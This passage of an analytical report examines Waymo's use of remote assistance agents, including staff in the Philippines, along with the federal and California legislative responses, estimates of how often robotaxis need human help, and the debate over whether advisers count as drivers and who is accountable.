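In February, Markey had asked for a description of every recorded crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo withheld its answer as confidential business information. Markey's staff cite an NTSB page dated 3 March for the agent's mistake, so in that case at least, the public learned more from a federal investigation than from Waymo's reply to the senator.

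### What officials have done

On 16 February, one day before Waymo disclosed its English and licence requirements, Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate remote staff abroad. He worried that they might not understand English or American road signs, and that they might even control cars directly. According to Carter, Peña had testified that Waymo employs "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines, but Peña had told the senators that the agents do not drive. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reproduced a post on X that had already used Carter's phrase the day after the hearing. Carter's one example of the danger, a fatal freeway crash in California, involved an ordinary commercial driver.

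The department said it would respond to Carter, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. On 31 March 2026, Markey separately urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He was more measured than at the hearing, writing that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. It is unclear whether either agency has since replied substantively. NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry concerns the school bus recall.

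Markey also promised a bill setting standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for latency and for reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

A House committee has moved further, though mainly for trucks and buses. On 22 May, the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite that title, the full House had not voted when they wrote in June. Under the bill, companies could station their remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers only in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *The BUILD America 250 Act*, thinks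 this rule likely reflects the concerns raised at the Senate hearing. The rule applies to commercial motor vehicles in interstate commerce, so it would probably not cover Waymo's taxis.

Markey wrote in February that Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States. Waymo already served Miami by then, but it did not say in its letter whether agents in the Philippines advise cars there. Florida may allow this if its rule covers only people who drive cars remotely.

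California considered a much stricter rule. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a March version of the bill that would have required remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence. That version would also have required at least one of them for every three robotaxis. The committee's analysis mentions Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill imposed the same requirements on two very different jobs.

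Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 30 September. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), remote drivers must be in the United States and hold US licences. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Dave Cortese, summarises the rule in the same way and does not mention remote assistants. Waymo says it has no remote drivers. Unless the statute defines that term broadly, the company could keep its agents in the Philippines after the law takes effect in July 2028.

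## Whether a car that asks for help is driverless

The public argument about Waymo's agents mixes three claims: that people secretly drive the cars, that the cars often need help, and that anyone who advises a car is its driver, legally or technically. Each could be true without the others. A car might ask for advice on every street without anyone steering it, and an agent who advised a car once a month might still count as its driver while giving the advice.

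### Whether people secretly drive the cars

Futurism reports that Waymo had given so few details about its agents that people speculated online that its fleet had no real autonomy. Those theories can be tested against figures Waymo released in February 2026. About 70 agents were on duty at any time, while the fleet drove four million miles and gave 400,000 rides a week.

For each hour an agent spent on duty, the fleet drove about 340 miles and gave 34 rides. The ratio of about 43 cars per agent counts the whole fleet, including cars that were parked or charging. If cars on the road average 15 to 20 mph, including stops, it takes 17 to 23 of them to cover 340 miles in an hour, too many for one person to drive continuously.

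To drive the whole fleet remotely, Waymo would have needed about 1,200 to 1,600 people at the controls at all hours, or about 5,000 to 6,700 people working 40 hours a week. The count of 70 comes from Waymo alone and could be too low, but the company would have to be hiding thousands of remote drivers if people were driving the whole fleet.

If all 70 agents did nothing but drive one car each at 20 mph, they could cover about 6% of the fleet's miles, so remote driving on a smaller scale is arithmetically possible. The evidence against it is Waymo's statement to Markey that nobody can start driving its cars remotely. Even Koopman, who thinks Waymo's agents are drivers in a practical sense, writes in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that he does not expect overseas staff with steering wheels to be driving robotaxis down American streets.

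### How often the cars need people

The same figures are much weaker evidence of how often agents help. If every agent were always busy and each reply took 30 seconds, each agent could give 120 replies an hour while the fleet drove 340 miles per agent. That would be one reply every 2.8 miles, or three or four per ride. A passenger might reasonably hesitate to call a car that got help that often driverless.

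The real rate is almost certainly lower. Requests arrive unevenly, so a service that answers promptly needs spare agents, and the 70 include the Event Response Team, which has other duties. Agents would send one reply every 14 miles if they spent a fifth of their time on replies, or one every 142 miles if they spent 2%. Waymo's staffing is compatible with all of these rates. Waymo says most requests lapse before an agent replies, so the cars must send more requests than agents answer.

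Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the number of agents as an important clue to how often the cars need help. The number is only a clue because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose the rate itself. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

Waymo tracks the rate by city and time of day to plan its staffing. In its letter to Markey, the company gives two reasons for keeping the rate confidential. It says the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the ADS performs, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. It also says the data would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to grow. May Mobility told Markey that companies don't measure these things in a standard way, so published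 numbers could mislead.

The objection to raw counts is fair, because a car that asks for confirmation when it could safely proceed will ask more often and may be safer for it. But Markey also asked how often a person's input changed the car's plan, which would be harder to misread, and Waymo withheld that too. The commercial reason is more convincing, since the rate would help a competitor estimate Waymo's staffing cost per mile, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the rate from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

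Koopman (2025), a critic, also gives a safety reason for caution. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he warns that measuring how often cars ask for help can make them less safe if it pressures companies to reduce the number. He thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car failed to detect that it needed help. The freeway construction zones may be an example. A low rate could therefore mean that the software rarely needs help or that it fails to detect when it does, so the rate would need to be read alongside the incident record.

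Koopman also recalls that when people learned that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, needed frequent human help, they treated this as something of a scandal. He thinks they were wrong, because other companies also rely on such help, and for good reason.

California's utilities commission collects a rough proxy for how often cars need help. It defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo (2026) told the commission that it considers its regular stoppage data confidential, but it released the figures for the San Francisco power cut. There were nearly 1,600 stoppages, or almost two for each of the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area. That was an exceptional day, and Waymo says that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic. It also says that without expert review of each stop,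 nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.

The filing does describe one situation in which the cars depend on people. A car that asks for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an agent has dealt with the request. Waymo's statement that most requests resolve themselves may still be true, but evidently not for every type of request.

### The case that advisers are drivers

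Peña told the Senate that an agent's information is "just one additional input" to the ADS. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input. In a modern car, a computer combines the pedal's position with other data to set the torque at the wheels, yet the person pressing the pedal is driving. Someone who provides just one additional input can therefore still be a driver.

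Koopman's best example is an incident in San Francisco in which an agent told a Waymo that a red light was green, and the car entered the intersection. This led to a mishap involving a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter an intersection on red is normally the driver and takes the blame. He asks what the agent was doing, if not driving. He concludes that in current systems, all remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle should probably be called driving.

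The analogy is weaker than the example, because a driver uses a pedal continuously, whereas an agent answers a single question and the car can decline the advice. But at that intersection, as with the Austin school bus, the decision to go depended on a person's judgement, which the car could do little to check.

Koopman also suggests that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help and then return to Level 4. SAE's standard allows a car to change levels during a trip. But at Level 2, as Waymo explains in its filing to the utilities commission, a human driver must monitor the car continuously and be ready to take control at any moment. Waymo's agents do neither, so a Waymo at Level 2 would have no driver. The label fits Waymo's arrangement poorly, even if Koopman is right that the car lacks a judgement it needs.

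Koopman complained in early February that Waymo had avoided plainly denying in writing that its assistants are drivers. The company came close to doing so on 17 February, when it told Markey that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" and that the ADS is responsible for all real-time driving tasks. But in April, Koopman called the companies' letters "really problematic" because they imply that remote staff have no responsibility for safety.

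### What the definitions cover

California's regulations, which the state's DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. The last draft before adoption, the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), defines a remote assistant as someone who provides information or advice so that a car can continue its trip when it "encounters a situation it cannot manage". It defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gears.

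The first definition describes Waymo's agents well. It presupposes that a driverless car will meet situations it cannot manage, so a car that asks for help can still be driverless. The definition sets no limit on how often a car may ask.

The second definition could support Koopman's reading, however, because the same draft includes detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events in the dynamic driving task. Someone who tells a car whether a light is red is classifying something on the road, and so arguably doing part of that task. But the draft's examples of remote driving all involve operating the vehicle's controls, and if every classification counted as driving, a remote assistant could do little without becoming a driver. Waymo's reading is more natural, but the text doesn't completely rule out Koopman's.

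The wording largely follows the industry's own. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department revised both definitions to match SAE's after companies objected that its proposals did not fit industry standards. California's rules therefore show that regulators accept the distinction, but they are not independent evidence that SAE's distinction is the right one.

The California law that Newsom signed in September 2026 requires remote drivers to be in the United States. If that law uses the same definition, and a court reads "part" of the dynamic driving task as broadly as Koopman might, Waymo would have to stop using its agents in the Philippines for such questions in California.

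California regulates remote assistants in any case. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces qualification, permitting and training standards that cover both jobs. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* applies these requirements to commercial services as well as to testing.

### What the 2025 audit checked

Waymo can also cite the TÜV SÜD audit. According to Waymo (2025), the audit found that its policies and practices followed the industry consortium's best-practice document. Waymo adds in its letter to Markey that the auditors reviewed cybersecurity and assessed whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

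The audit is useful outside support for the claim that the agents only advise. It does not resolve Koopman's objection, because the auditors applied the industry's distinction, which he disputes. Koopman thinks the consortium's document needs a lot of work to address practical safety concerns, and he rejects any use of it to suggest that assistants play no part in safety.

The public summaries give no error rates, response times or request rates, and the full audit report does not appear to be public. Waymo announced the results in November 2025, before the San Francisco power cut and the wrong answer in Austin. Even an accurate audit of policies and practices might not show how the service would cope with a surge in requests. TÜV SÜD also did a separate audit of how Waymo builds its safety case, the formal argument that its cars are safe enough to deploy.

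### What other companies' staff can do

Tesla's remote staff have more power than those at the other six companies. Besides giving advice, they can change a car's path or destination, reboot its systems and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive the car at up to 10 mph, which requires checks on the connection and the car's condition. An agent who does this is a remote driver by SAE's definition, even if this rarely happens.

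Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Waymo refuses to use remote driving, and a police officer had to move one of its cars near the Austin shooting. Strictly separating advice from driving makes Waymo's claim to be driverless clearer, but it may leave more stuck cars for other people to deal with.

Chinese companies have also given remote staff more control than Waymo does. Baidu's robotaxis launched with remote operators who could take control if necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can’t quit humans* (2025).

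Zoox, Aurora and May Mobility all told Markey that their staff cannot drive remotely. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, see its planned actions, and assess a scene or suggest a path. May Mobility's agents have no access to the systems that control speed, braking and steering. Aurora's Interiano compares its specialists' advice to a traditional dispatcher's advice to a human driver. If no specialist responds, the truck should reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

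These arrangements are similar to Waymo's, so Koopman's argument would apply to all of them. If a Zoox assistant wrongly said that a light was green, the same question would arise about who had decided to go.

Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph is harder to classify because the agent decides when the car moves. Tesla lists its similar nudges as commands, separately from direct control. The classification depends largely on whether the automated driving system can still refuse the movement or stop for an obstacle. Waymo does not specify this for the tool in its letter.

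### Who is accountable for bad advice

Andrew Miller, who writes the transport newsletter *Changing Lanes*, argues in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026) that critics are wrong to treat the use of agents as an embarrassing admission. He says a well-designed system should recognise its limits and ask for human judgement, since the alternatives are cars that freeze or guess when they are unsure. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and truckers consult their fleet managers, he says, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. He adds that waiting for software that can handle every situation would mean waiting forever, while human drivers go on killing people.

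This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that asking for help proves the technology doesn't work. It is less effective against Koopman, who also expects robotaxis to need people for the foreseeable future and says that this is not inherently bad. Miller's comparisons also leave out responsibility. A taxi driver who follows a dispatcher's bad advice into an intersection is still responsible for entering it, but a Waymo has no driver on board, and Koopman notes that the car cannot be responsible for anything because it is not a legal person. Miller accepts that using staff in other countries makes accountability harder, and he criticises the industry for preferring not to draw attention to its remote assistance.

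In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman says accountability matters more than whether existing standards call remote assistants drivers. He worries that neither a robotaxi's designer nor its operator will be answerable when a mishap involves a human assistant. He also doesn't want to put all the blame on poorly protected remote workers, because that would probably do little for road safety.

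Koopman has since proposed six roles to replace the simple choice between "assistant" and "driver". *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists them as operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. An agent who tells a car whether a school bus has active signals would presumably be a decision-maker. That term describes the job better than "assistant" or "driver" because it reflects the agent's influence without implying that the agent steers, but it doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake.

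Treating agents as drivers in law would have serious consequences for them. If a statute names a remote driver as the vehicle's operator, that person could face traffic charges, be subject to drink-driving laws and have a duty to report accidents, according to a legal discussion in Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*. The company could still be liable for its worker's negligence, and injured people could still bring product-liability claims over the vehicle or its software.

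California's new rules let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car commits a moving violation in autonomous mode. Under the California DMV draft, a car is in autonomous mode when its automated driving system is performing the dynamic driving task. Waymo insists that its system keeps performing that task throughout a request for help. By that account, Waymo would receive the notice for a violation caused by an agent's wrong answer. If the car left autonomous mode whenever it asked for help, as Koopman suggests, this way of holding the company responsible might not apply.
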